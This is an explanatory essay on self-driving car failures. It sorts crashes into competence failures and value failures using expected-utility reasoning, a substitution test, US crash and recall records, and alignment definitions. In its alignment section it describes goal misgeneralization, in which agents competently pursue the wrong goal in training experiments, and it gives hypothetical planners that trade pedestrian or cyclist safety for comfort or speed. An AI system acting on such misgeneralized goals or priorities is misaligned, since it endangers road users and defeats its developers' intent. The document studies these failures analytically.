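# Do real AI failures come from wrong values or from misperception and incompetence?

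## How a self-driving car decides, and who records its failures

An AI system that acts in the world can do harm through a competence failure or a value failure. In a competence failure, the system has an inaccurate picture of the situation, predicts wrongly what will happen next, or carries out a sound plan badly. Misperception is a competence failure in which the system fails to detect or misidentifies something around it. In a value failure, the system ranks the possible outcomes wrongly, given its picture of the situation, for instance by putting a smooth ride ahead of a pedestrian's safety. Which kind is more common matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because the two need different fixes. A car that never detected a pedestrian needs better detection, and changing its priorities would not help.

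Self-driving cars are a good place to look for an answer because they drive many miles on public roads, their failures can injure people, and government investigators with legal powers examine those failures. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the US industry. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo has since reported more than four million miles a week.

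Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and a total of 15 US cities with service. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles, though *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the total may include miles with a human supervisor.

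### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at the 25 mph speed limit, about 11 metres per second, down a street with parked cars on both sides. A pedestrian steps out from between two of them, 18 metres ahead. Engineers usually divide the software's task into perception, prediction, planning and control. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, sorts failures by the same four steps and adds localization (working out where the car is on its map) and a category for general system faults. Some companies now train a single network to turn sensor data into a path, but the four steps still describe what it has to do.

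The perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. While the parked cars hid the pedestrian, it could at most mark the gap as out of view. Now a head and a shoulder appear above a bonnet. The software has to work out whether those few pixels and laser returns belong to a person or to the parked car, and it needs several readings in a row to estimate a speed. It then passes on an entry such as "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, just right of the lane, moving left at walking pace", usually with a measure of confidence.

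Prediction takes that list and forecasts how each object will move. People change their minds, so it typically produces several possible paths with a probability for each. The pedestrian might have a 70 percent chance of walking on into the lane, a 25 percent chance of stopping at the edge of the parked cars and a 5 percent chance of stepping back. The forecast matters because the pedestrian is not yet in the car's way. Any mistake in the list carries over into the forecast. If perception had labelled the pedestrian as a signpost, prediction would have forecast no movement.

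Planning generates candidate manoeuvres (hold speed, brake gently, brake hard, swerve towards the oncoming lane) and picks one. The cost function enters here. It is the rule, written by engineers or learned from data, by which the planner scores possible actions, and in a simple version it is a weighted sum:

J(τ) = w₁ · collision risk(τ) + w₂ · discomfort(τ) + w₃ · delay(τ) + w₄ · rule-breaking(τ)

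Here τ is a candidate manoeuvre, each term measures how badly it does on one criterion, and the weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each criterion matters. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest J. Many designs also include hard limits that no manoeuvre may cross, whatever its score. The weights and limits express the system's priorities. The collision term combines those priorities with prediction, since it also depends on the forecast from the prediction stage.

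Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, during which the car travels a little over 3 metres. With gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, the car would need another 21 metres to stop, so it would still be going about 14 mph when it reached the pedestrian. With hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it would need about 9 metres and stop with more than 5 to spare, but it would throw the passengers against their belts and perhaps surprise the driver behind. Any sensible weighting favours the hard stop. A planner could choose the gentle one if it put far too much weight on comfort, or if its weights were good but its forecast gave the pedestrian only a tiny chance of walking on. A bystander would see the same late, soft braking in both cases.

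Control turns the chosen manoeuvre into brake pressure, throttle and steering angle, and corrects these as the car responds. On a wet road the tyres may slip and the car may stop later than planned, even if every earlier stage worked correctly. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the software can correct an early mistake, but it can also repeat it.

Older work on human drivers suggests that the label "planning" for software failures can cover both wrong values and mistaken beliefs. Khan and colleagues recount an analysis of 1,183 crash reports from the early 1990s, which attributed 44 percent of crashes to recognition errors and 23 percent to decision errors. The decision errors included misjudging a gap, which is a mistaken belief, and trying to beat a traffic light, which is usually a matter of the driver's priorities.

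### Driver assistance and automated driving

Cars differ in how much of this work the software does and who has to watch it. The standard scale, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. US crash-reporting rules use this scale, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels. A Level 1 system can help with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can handle both under some circumstances while the human driver stays fully and continuously engaged. At Level 3 the software performs the whole driving task in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over within a limited domain, such as a set of mapped city streets, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

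An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Levels 3 to 5. Waymo's driverless taxis run at Level 4. A prototype with a test driver aboard also counts if its makers intend the finished product to be an ADS. A Level 2 system is driver assistance, however capable it seems.

The difference between Level 2 and driverless cars matters for sorting failures. When a Level 2 car hits something, both the software and the human who was supposed to supervise it failed to respond, and investigators have to divide the cause between them. In a driverless car's crash, the software alone made the choice, unless it had help from remote staff, who answer the car's questions but don't steer it.

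### Four kinds of record

Public evidence about these failures comes mainly from four kinds of document, which differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the cause.

| Record | Who writes it | What triggers it | What it holds about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement report | The company running the test | A switch from automated to manual driving, because of a fault or for safety | A short description, often generic |
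| Standing General Order (SGO) crash report | The manufacturer or operator | A crash with the system active in the 30 seconds before it | A narrative of events |
| Part 573 recall report | The manufacturer | A finding that a safety defect exists | The defect and the fix |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation | The board's own investigators | A crash the board chooses to study | A reconstruction and a probable cause |

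California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required disengagement reports since 2014 from companies with testing permits. The latest release, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), came out in February and counts over 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. Nearly half of those, 4.192 million, had no driver aboard, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The reports are valuable because they catch trouble before it turns into a crash, but they contain little about its cause. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4 percent of the 2022 and 2023 reports, and the DMV had given companies no set categories to use. The reports also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit,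 including Waymo's commercial service. Waymo drives four million miles a week, so in a little over two weeks it drives as far as all of California's testers did in that year.

California is ending disengagement reporting under new rules adopted on April 28, 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others phasing in over the following months (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies will instead report miles driven, system failures, hard braking during tests, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it. According to the State Assembly paper, the DMV had until then learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news.

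The change makes it easier in some ways and harder in others to tell wrong values from incompetence. A hard-braking report must include the type of object that appeared to trigger the braking, which is more than most disengagement reports offered. But the rule applies only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, so the emergency stop on the 25 mph street above would go unreported. The new category of system failure covers malfunctions that keep the system from driving reliably, but a planner with bad priorities can be working as designed. If a test driver takes over because such a car is passing a cyclist too closely, the new rules may not count the event at all, though the old ones counted it as a disengagement. Police officers can partly fill the gap because they may now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, though the notice records only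 the violation and not its cause.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA has amended it three times, and the latest version took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if, for example, the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The State Assembly paper counts 927 crashes reported by automated-vehicle companies in the twelve months before June 2026.

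The 2025 amendment loosened the order. Companies now have more than one day to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report every minor ADS crash or any Level 2 crash that leads only to a tow. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 request to extend the programme by three years, NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often began several days after a report arrived. Consumer Reports, the US consumer organization, objected that the government should be strengthening the programme instead of scaling it back.

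These reports explain what happened much better than why it happened. The company writes the form's narrative of events before, during and after the crash, and may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. According to the guidance in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first reports may be incomplete, and companies must file them whether or not they have verified the facts. The guidance also cautions against comparing companies by their crash totals, because the order doesn't require them to report fleet size or mileage. The Level 2 data are less complete, because those cars mostly belong to private owners and a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

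**Part 573 reports** are safety defect filings, named after the part of the federal regulations that sets them out. Under US law driving software is vehicle equipment, so a dangerous flaw in it calls for a recall, just as a faulty brake line would. Once a manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA what the defect is, how it was discovered and how it will be remedied. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. The State Assembly paper recounts that a diagnostic function had treated a trivial rounding discrepancy as a mismatch in the car's location, the driving system had shut itself off, and the collision followed within 2.5 seconds. The recall covered three cars. This was clearly a competence failure, and a crash narrative without the engineering account would not have revealed it.

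Recall reports are limited because the manufacturer writes them and can describe a software change accurately without explaining why the old version behaved as it did. They also depend on somebody noticing a problem. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The car hit nobody, so there was no crash report, and NHTSA opened a defect investigation based on a media story.

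The NTSB investigates crashes, names a probable cause and makes recommendations. It is independent of NHTSA and cannot order a recall. Its investigators can obtain a vehicle's data logs and interview the engineers, so their reports come closest to showing what each of the four steps was doing during a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB published a timeline of how the software had classified her, and where it had expected her to go, in the seconds before impact. Investigations this detailed often take more than a year, and the NTSB has done them for only a few crashes involving automated vehicles.

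## How to tell a wrong value from an incompetent act

The expected-utility rule, decision theory's standard account of choice under uncertainty, separates a bad forecast from bad priorities. It tells a decision-maker to choose the action a that maximizes

Σₛ p(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (the pedestrian walks on, or stops), p(s) is the probability the decision-maker assigns to it, and U(a, s) is the value it places on the result of taking action a in that state. So p represents the system's beliefs, which come from perception and prediction, and U represents its priorities. The collision term in the planner's cost function J(τ) combines the two. A belief here is just a probability that the software assigns, explicitly or in effect, and neither "belief" nor "priority" implies that a car has a mind.

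### Three ways to go wrong

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead and has a 70 percent chance of walking on into the lane. Suppose a hard stop has a penalty of 10, a gentle stop has a penalty of 1, and hitting the pedestrian adds 10,000. (U is the penalty with a minus sign.) Gentle braking then has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,001, compared with 10 for the hard stop, so the car should brake hard.

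Suppose the prediction software gives the pedestrian only a 0.05 percent chance of walking on. The expected penalty for gentle braking then appears to be 1 + 0.0005 × 10,000 = 6, and the planner chooses it because of an error in p. Now suppose the software correctly predicts a 70 percent chance, but the planner sets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 10. The expected penalty for gentle braking is 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, so the planner chooses it again. This time the error is in U, which treats hitting a person as no worse than a sharp stop.

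A car can also have the right p and U and still fail to take the best action. The planner may run out of computing time before it evaluates the hard stop, or the brakes may deliver half the pressure the software commanded. Failures to find or carry out the best action are competence failures, as are errors in p, while errors in U are value failures.

By the same arithmetic with the correct penalties, the car should brake hard whenever the chance of the pedestrian walking on exceeds a threshold of (10 − 1) / 10,000, or 0.09 percent. If it fails to brake hard, its behaviour alone cannot show whether its estimate of that chance was too low or its threshold was too high.

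### The substitution test

Often more than one thing is wrong at once. The substitution test is a way to sort such cases. An investigator considers the system as it was just before the harm and asks whether the harm would still have happened if the system's beliefs had been correct and its priorities unchanged. The investigator then asks the same question with the original beliefs and corrected priorities.

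Suppose four driverless cars, on different days, approach a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The chance that the pedestrian will step out is 100 in 100,000. Under correct priorities, a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a short delay, so a car should slow down whenever that chance exceeds 10 in 100,000. None of the four slows down, and each hits the pedestrian.

| Car | Its estimate (per 100,000) | Its threshold (per 100,000) | With correct beliefs alone | With correct priorities alone |
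|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken car | 5 | 10 | Slows | Drives on |
| Impatient car | 100 | 200 | Drives on | Slows |
| Car with two small errors | 20 | 50 | Slows | Slows |
| Car with two large errors | 5 | 200 | Drives on | Drives on |

The mistaken car identified a pedestrian half hidden by a bin as a post. Its threshold for braking was right, so this is a competence failure. The impatient car's estimate was accurate, but its designers had set a high threshold for braking to shorten journeys, so this is a value failure.

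The car with two small errors underrated the risk and was also somewhat too willing to accept it. Repairing either flaw would have prevented the crash, which means the crash needed both. For the car with two large errors, repairing only one flaw would not have been enough, because the other could still cause the crash by itself. A company that fixed only the detection software would see the same crash again. Both cases belong in a mixed category.

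"Correct beliefs" should mean the probabilities that a well-built system would have assigned at the same moment with the same sensors. If the term meant perfect foresight, almost every value failure would count as a competence failure. Even the impatient car would have slowed, at any of these thresholds, if it had been certain that the pedestrian was about to step out. Using a well-built system as the standard does make the test harder to apply, because someone has to judge what such a system could have known.

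Two other kinds of case can look like the car with two large errors, since neither repair helps. One is a failure of search or execution, such as the weak brakes. A case is of this kind if the harm would have vanished had the car carried out the action that its own beliefs and priorities favoured. The other is bad luck. If the true chance of stepping out had been 5 in 100,000, a car with correct beliefs and priorities would have driven on, and a pedestrian would have stepped out about one time in 20,000. The car has not failed in either sense, because that harm follows from accepting any risk at all.

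### Whose priorities count as correct

The example stipulated a correct threshold of 10 in 100,000. On a real street, at least four parties could claim the right to set it. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the local traffic code forbids crossing the solid centre line. The car's designers may have told it to cross slowly when the other side looks clear, because a stranded car holds up buses and ambulances. The rider is late and wants to go. Residents might prefer that the car wait or that it cross. If it crosses and clips a motorcycle, it had the wrong priorities by the traffic code's standard but acted correctly by its designers' standard.

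The same person can hold different standards for their own car and for other people's. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts survey research by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people wanted their own car always to save its occupants but other people's cars to minimize total harm. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of that research, presents the conflict as a social dilemma. Mercedes faced this conflict in 2016, when its representative Christoph von Hugo told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would prioritize their occupants. After a public outcry, he said the remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. Nyholm (2018), in an earlier survey of the field, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asks whether everyone's car should have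 the same "ethics settings". The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks a city or a society has to agree on the answers, since they affect everyone on the road.

Traffic law and ordinary road safety are the most workable standard for sorting crashes. They exist before the crash, they apply to every company, and the public has at least some say in them. The drawback is that a car's behavior can then count as a value failure even when the car does exactly what its makers intended. The fault then lies in the makers' choice, and training the car to follow their intentions more faithfully would not help. Alignment researchers mostly judge a system by what its developer or operator wants instead.

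### How alignment researchers draw the line

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition, known as intent alignment, concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and ability. If A thinks H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned. Learning more about H would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano prefers the narrow definition because the problems it leaves out seem much less urgent and probably need different techniques. He concedes that it is imprecise, partly because an AI system's motive can't be inferred directly from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximize it.

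Other researchers start from systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards. Langosco and colleagues (2022), quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), described how an agent can keep its capabilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end instead of the coin.

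*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts pursuing a wrong goal with losing capability in a single experiment. An agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and it learned to follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle and kept following the bot, despite repeated penalties that it could observe.

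Shah and colleagues (2022) set three conditions for goal misgeneralization. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning; its behaviour there must not fit the intended goal; and the behaviour must fit some other goal, which the system need not represent internally. Langosco and colleagues leave out the first condition and require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. The two definitions therefore classify an agent differently if it pursues the wrong goal but also could not have achieved the right one. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure. In the substitution test it would fall in the mixed category, because neither repair alone would help.

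Ordinary changes to training can sometimes fix a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 25-step games in which it collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters, which were nearly always present. In 200-step games, the agent kept gathering shields after it had destroyed the monsters, although only apples earned a reward. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. More varied training is also the obvious remedy for a camera system trained on too few snowstorms.

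However, making a system more competent can do damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of which outcomes are good. If the model of good outcomes is biased, a more accurate world model helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Suppose a self-driving car puts too little weight on cyclists' safety, but leaves them a wide margin because it measures distances badly and is designed to avoid scraping its paint. With a better lidar, it may start passing cyclists within a few inches.

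*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, instead defines misalignment as harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent, and a mistake as harm it did not know its outputs would cause. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if only a separate probe reading its internal activity could detect that reason. Harm from flawed training data or badly chosen rewards therefore counts as misalignment. Harm counts as a mistake when the reason for it lies outside the system and its training, as when a system jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

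Shah and colleagues (2025) say these areas overlap. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they expect more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering to reduce them, and because they think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. Among other safeguards, they suggest deploying a system in stages, as with self-driving cars, and raising the stakes as engineers find and fix problems.

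These schemes can classify the same crash in several ways. Suppose a company wants its car to leave a metre and a half when passing cyclists, but trains the driving network on recordings of human drivers who habitually leave half a metre. The car detects a cyclist, correctly predicts the cyclist's path, passes at half a metre and catches the handlebars.

By the substitution test, this is a value failure, because the car's beliefs about the road were right. Shah and colleagues (2025) would call it misalignment, because the cause was in the training data. It would not count as goal misgeneralization for Shah and colleagues (2022), whose definition requires correct feedback in training. It could count if the recordings had shown only generous passes on wide roads, and the network had learned to hold the middle of the lane instead of learning to give cyclists room. By Christiano's definition,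 the answer depends on motive. If the network was in some sense trying to do what the company wanted but had learned the wrong idea of what that was, it was aligned but mistaken, like the assistant who bought apples. A planner that just applies fixed weights doesn't represent what anybody wants, and it is hard to say what it is trying to do.

The schemes can also classify perception errors differently. Suppose a car fails to detect a wheelchair user because very few appeared in its training images. The substitution test, Christiano's definition and the 2022 account of misgeneralization all treat this as a failure of competence. Under the 2025 definition, it could be a mistake, because the car lacked a capability, or misalignment, because the cause was poor training data. The case for misalignment is stronger if a probe could have found the wheelchair in the network's internal activity. Two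 analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a set of crashes and still attribute very different shares of them to misalignment.

### Choosing between victims

The best-known debate about the values of self-driving cars concerns an extreme case in which a crash is certain and the car can only choose whom to hit. The case comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In the most famous version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In routine driving, the car trades small changes in risk against speed or comfort rather than choosing a victim, such as when it sets its speed past parked cars or decides how much room to give a cyclist.

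In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used an online game to ask the public whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. In a typical scene, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, one of them a boy. Players click on the outcome they prefer, usually for 13 scenes. The scenes vary nine factors, including the number of lives, species, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, they calculated how much it changed the probability that players would spare a character, averaged over all the other factors.

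Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which the researchers labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries, showed a stronger preference for the young and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

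Some of these preferences conflict with official guidance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow public opinion on this, but they warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. The players chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any population. The scenes also state the outcome of each action as certain, so the experiment fixes p in the expected-utility rule and measures only U.

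That certainty is one of the main things critics object to. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identify three differences between programming a car for crashes and solving a trolley problem. Programmers set a policy in advance for many situations, while the bystander at the switch decides once. Real crashes raise questions of legal and moral responsibility, which philosophers ask their students to set aside. And a car has to act on probabilities rather than known outcomes. An essay from Brookings, a US policy institute, similarly describes driving as a sequence of decisions in a changing environment, where a car may never face a single yes-or-no dilemma.

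Others doubt that a car could face such a choice and act on it. Himmelreich argues that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash would also be moving too fast to make a meaningful choice about whom to hit. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order, the safest response to anyone within its braking distance is always to brake hard and not to swerve. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues (2020) argue that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. In August 2026 the French car site Caradisiac reported in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* that David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, regards the trolley case as a myth, though the site was sceptical of his claim.

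Defenders reply that a thought experiment can be useful even if its scenario is unlikely. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) treats trolley cases as idealizations, like the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly. Removing uncertainty helps people see what they care about. This is a good answer if the aim is to work out what U should be, but it isn't evidence that forced choices cause many crashes.

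Krügel and Uhl (2022) reply in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars constantly distribute risk among road users in everyday driving, whether or not anyone designed them to, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not avoid the problem. For example, a car between a cyclist and an oncoming van can move 30 centimetres towards the van, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to the van's driver and the car's own passengers. On this view, the trolley case is an extreme version of a trade-off that every car has to make.

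No published investigation of an automated-car crash appears to describe a forced choice between victims. Nyholm recounts three early, much-discussed crashes, none of which involved choosing which person to hit. In 2016, a Google test car hit a bus, and a Tesla on Autopilot crashed after its sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The third was the Uber crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg.

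This absence is weak evidence of how rare forced choices are, because driverless cars have not yet driven far enough. The blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* points out that even one case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year worldwide. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would contain about 0.02 cases on average, and its fleet, driving four million miles a week, would average one case in nearly 58 years. Over the same miles, its cars choose how fast to pass parked cars and how much room to give cyclists many times, so any error in their priorities is far more likely to do harm in these routine choices.

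## Cars that misread the road or other drivers

A car's software has to detect a cyclist and predict where the cyclist will go before it can set how much room to give. The simplest failure at this stage is to miss an object. Detection software typically gives each candidate object a confidence score and discards those below a cutoff. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it fills few pixels, returns few laser pulses and lets the road behind it show through.

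The software can also detect an object but classify it wrongly, for instance by taking a cyclist for a parked motorcycle. NHTSA treats detection and classification as separate abilities. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked how far away the company's cars can detect an object, and how far away they can classify one, in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare.

Small errors in position or timing can cause a crash. At 50 metres, a one-degree error in direction shifts an object's estimated position sideways by almost 0.9 metres, which can put a cyclist on the wrong side of a lane line. In the earlier example, where a pedestrian stepped out 18 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, a hard stop left a little over 5 metres to spare. The car covers that distance in half a second, so detecting the pedestrian half a second late would use up the margin.

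Even with every object correctly found, labelled and placed, the software can be wrong about what one of them will do next.

### A bus and a towed pickup

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead, but then the rear section swung across and hid the front one. The software inferred that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late. It hit the bus at 10 mph, according to The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* (2023), and Cruise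 reported no injuries.

A self-driving car should usually keep track of objects it can no longer see, since a child who walks behind a van is still there. But this car should have relied on the rear of the bus, which was in plain view. According to Cruise's explanation, reported by The Robot Report, it reacted instead to the predicted movement of the front section. Cruise traced the problem to a software release from that January and updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash.

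By the substitution test, this was a competence failure. If the software had forecast that the bus would slow, the same planner would have braked sooner. Correcting the planner's priorities would have done little, because the software expected the bus to move out of the way and so forecast no collision to weigh against a smoother ride.

Waymo's software made a different forecasting mistake in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both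 cars ran the same software, so they were more likely than two human drivers to misjudge the pickup in the same way.

Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank, but it wrote in its description of the defect that the software could wrongly predict the path of a towed vehicle that sat at a persistent angle and did not track behind the vehicle pulling it. Waymo did not publish the actual prediction. A vehicle's heading and wheels usually show where it is going, but this pickup's did not match the direction in which the tow truck was pulling it. That fits a company statement in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, which attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024.

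This was also a competence failure. A correct forecast would have shown the pickup staying partly in the lane, which would have been every reason to slow down or move over. The substitution test considers what a car with correct priorities would have done. An extremely cautious car might have kept clear of any odd-looking vehicle, whatever its forecast, but if the test allowed unlimited caution, nearly every misperception would count as a value failure.

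### Why a wrong forecast is a mistaken belief

An engineer could reasonably classify both crashes as planning failures. In each, the car detected the vehicle ahead and its software planned to keep going. Some designs also use a single network for both forecasting and planning. Combining them makes technical sense because other drivers respond to what the car does.

Suppose a driverless car could move into a gap in front of a van. Whether the van's driver makes room depends partly on whether the car starts to move over, so the software needs a separate forecast for each manoeuvre it considers. In the expected-utility rule, p(s) becomes p(s | a), the probability of s if the car takes action a. Suppose waiting for the next gap has a penalty of 100 and hitting a van that doesn't yield has a penalty of 1,000. If the software estimates a 95 percent chance that the van will yield, moving over has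 an expected penalty of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the car moves over. If the true chance is only 60 percent, the correct expected penalty is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, and the same planner would have waited if its forecast had been accurate.

The planner's priorities were fine, and the error was in the 95 percent forecast that the van driver would yield, even though anyone watching would call the merge aggressive and the log would show that the planner chose it. Engineers can check that forecast. If they collect a thousand cases in which the software gave the same figure and only 600 drivers yielded, the software was wrong. They can't use traffic recordings in the same way to check whether the collision penalty should be 2,000 instead of 1,000, because that depends on how much a collision ought to count against a delay. A forecast is therefore one of the system's beliefs, whichever team maintains the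 code. An exception is a forecast in which engineers deliberately exaggerate a risk to make the car more careful, because the exaggeration reflects a priority and not a belief about what other drivers will do.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars also repeatedly hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the sixteen caused an injury. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded" to it.

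The "or" makes these collisions harder to sort than the bus crash. A car had a competence failure if it missed a chain, detected it too late to stop, or recognized a closed gate but expected it to open. But if a car correctly identified a gate and its planner gave little weight to avoiding it, that was a value failure. Waymo's filing does not divide the sixteen collisions between these possibilities. Most were probably competence failures, because hitting a closed gate does little to advance a planner's goals, but this is a guess about a design that Waymo hasn't described. Waymo was more explicit about a possible mixture in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which attributed driving into freeway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the zone.

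Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began its investigation, and it finished installing the main update across its fleet on December 26, 2024. It reported that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. That result doesn't show whether detection or the planner's penalties had been at fault, because a single software release can change both.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

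Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise at all times. It relies on cameras alone, while other companies add radar or lidar, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called unnecessary (Newsday, 2026). NHTSA began investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, according to the agency's opening memo, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

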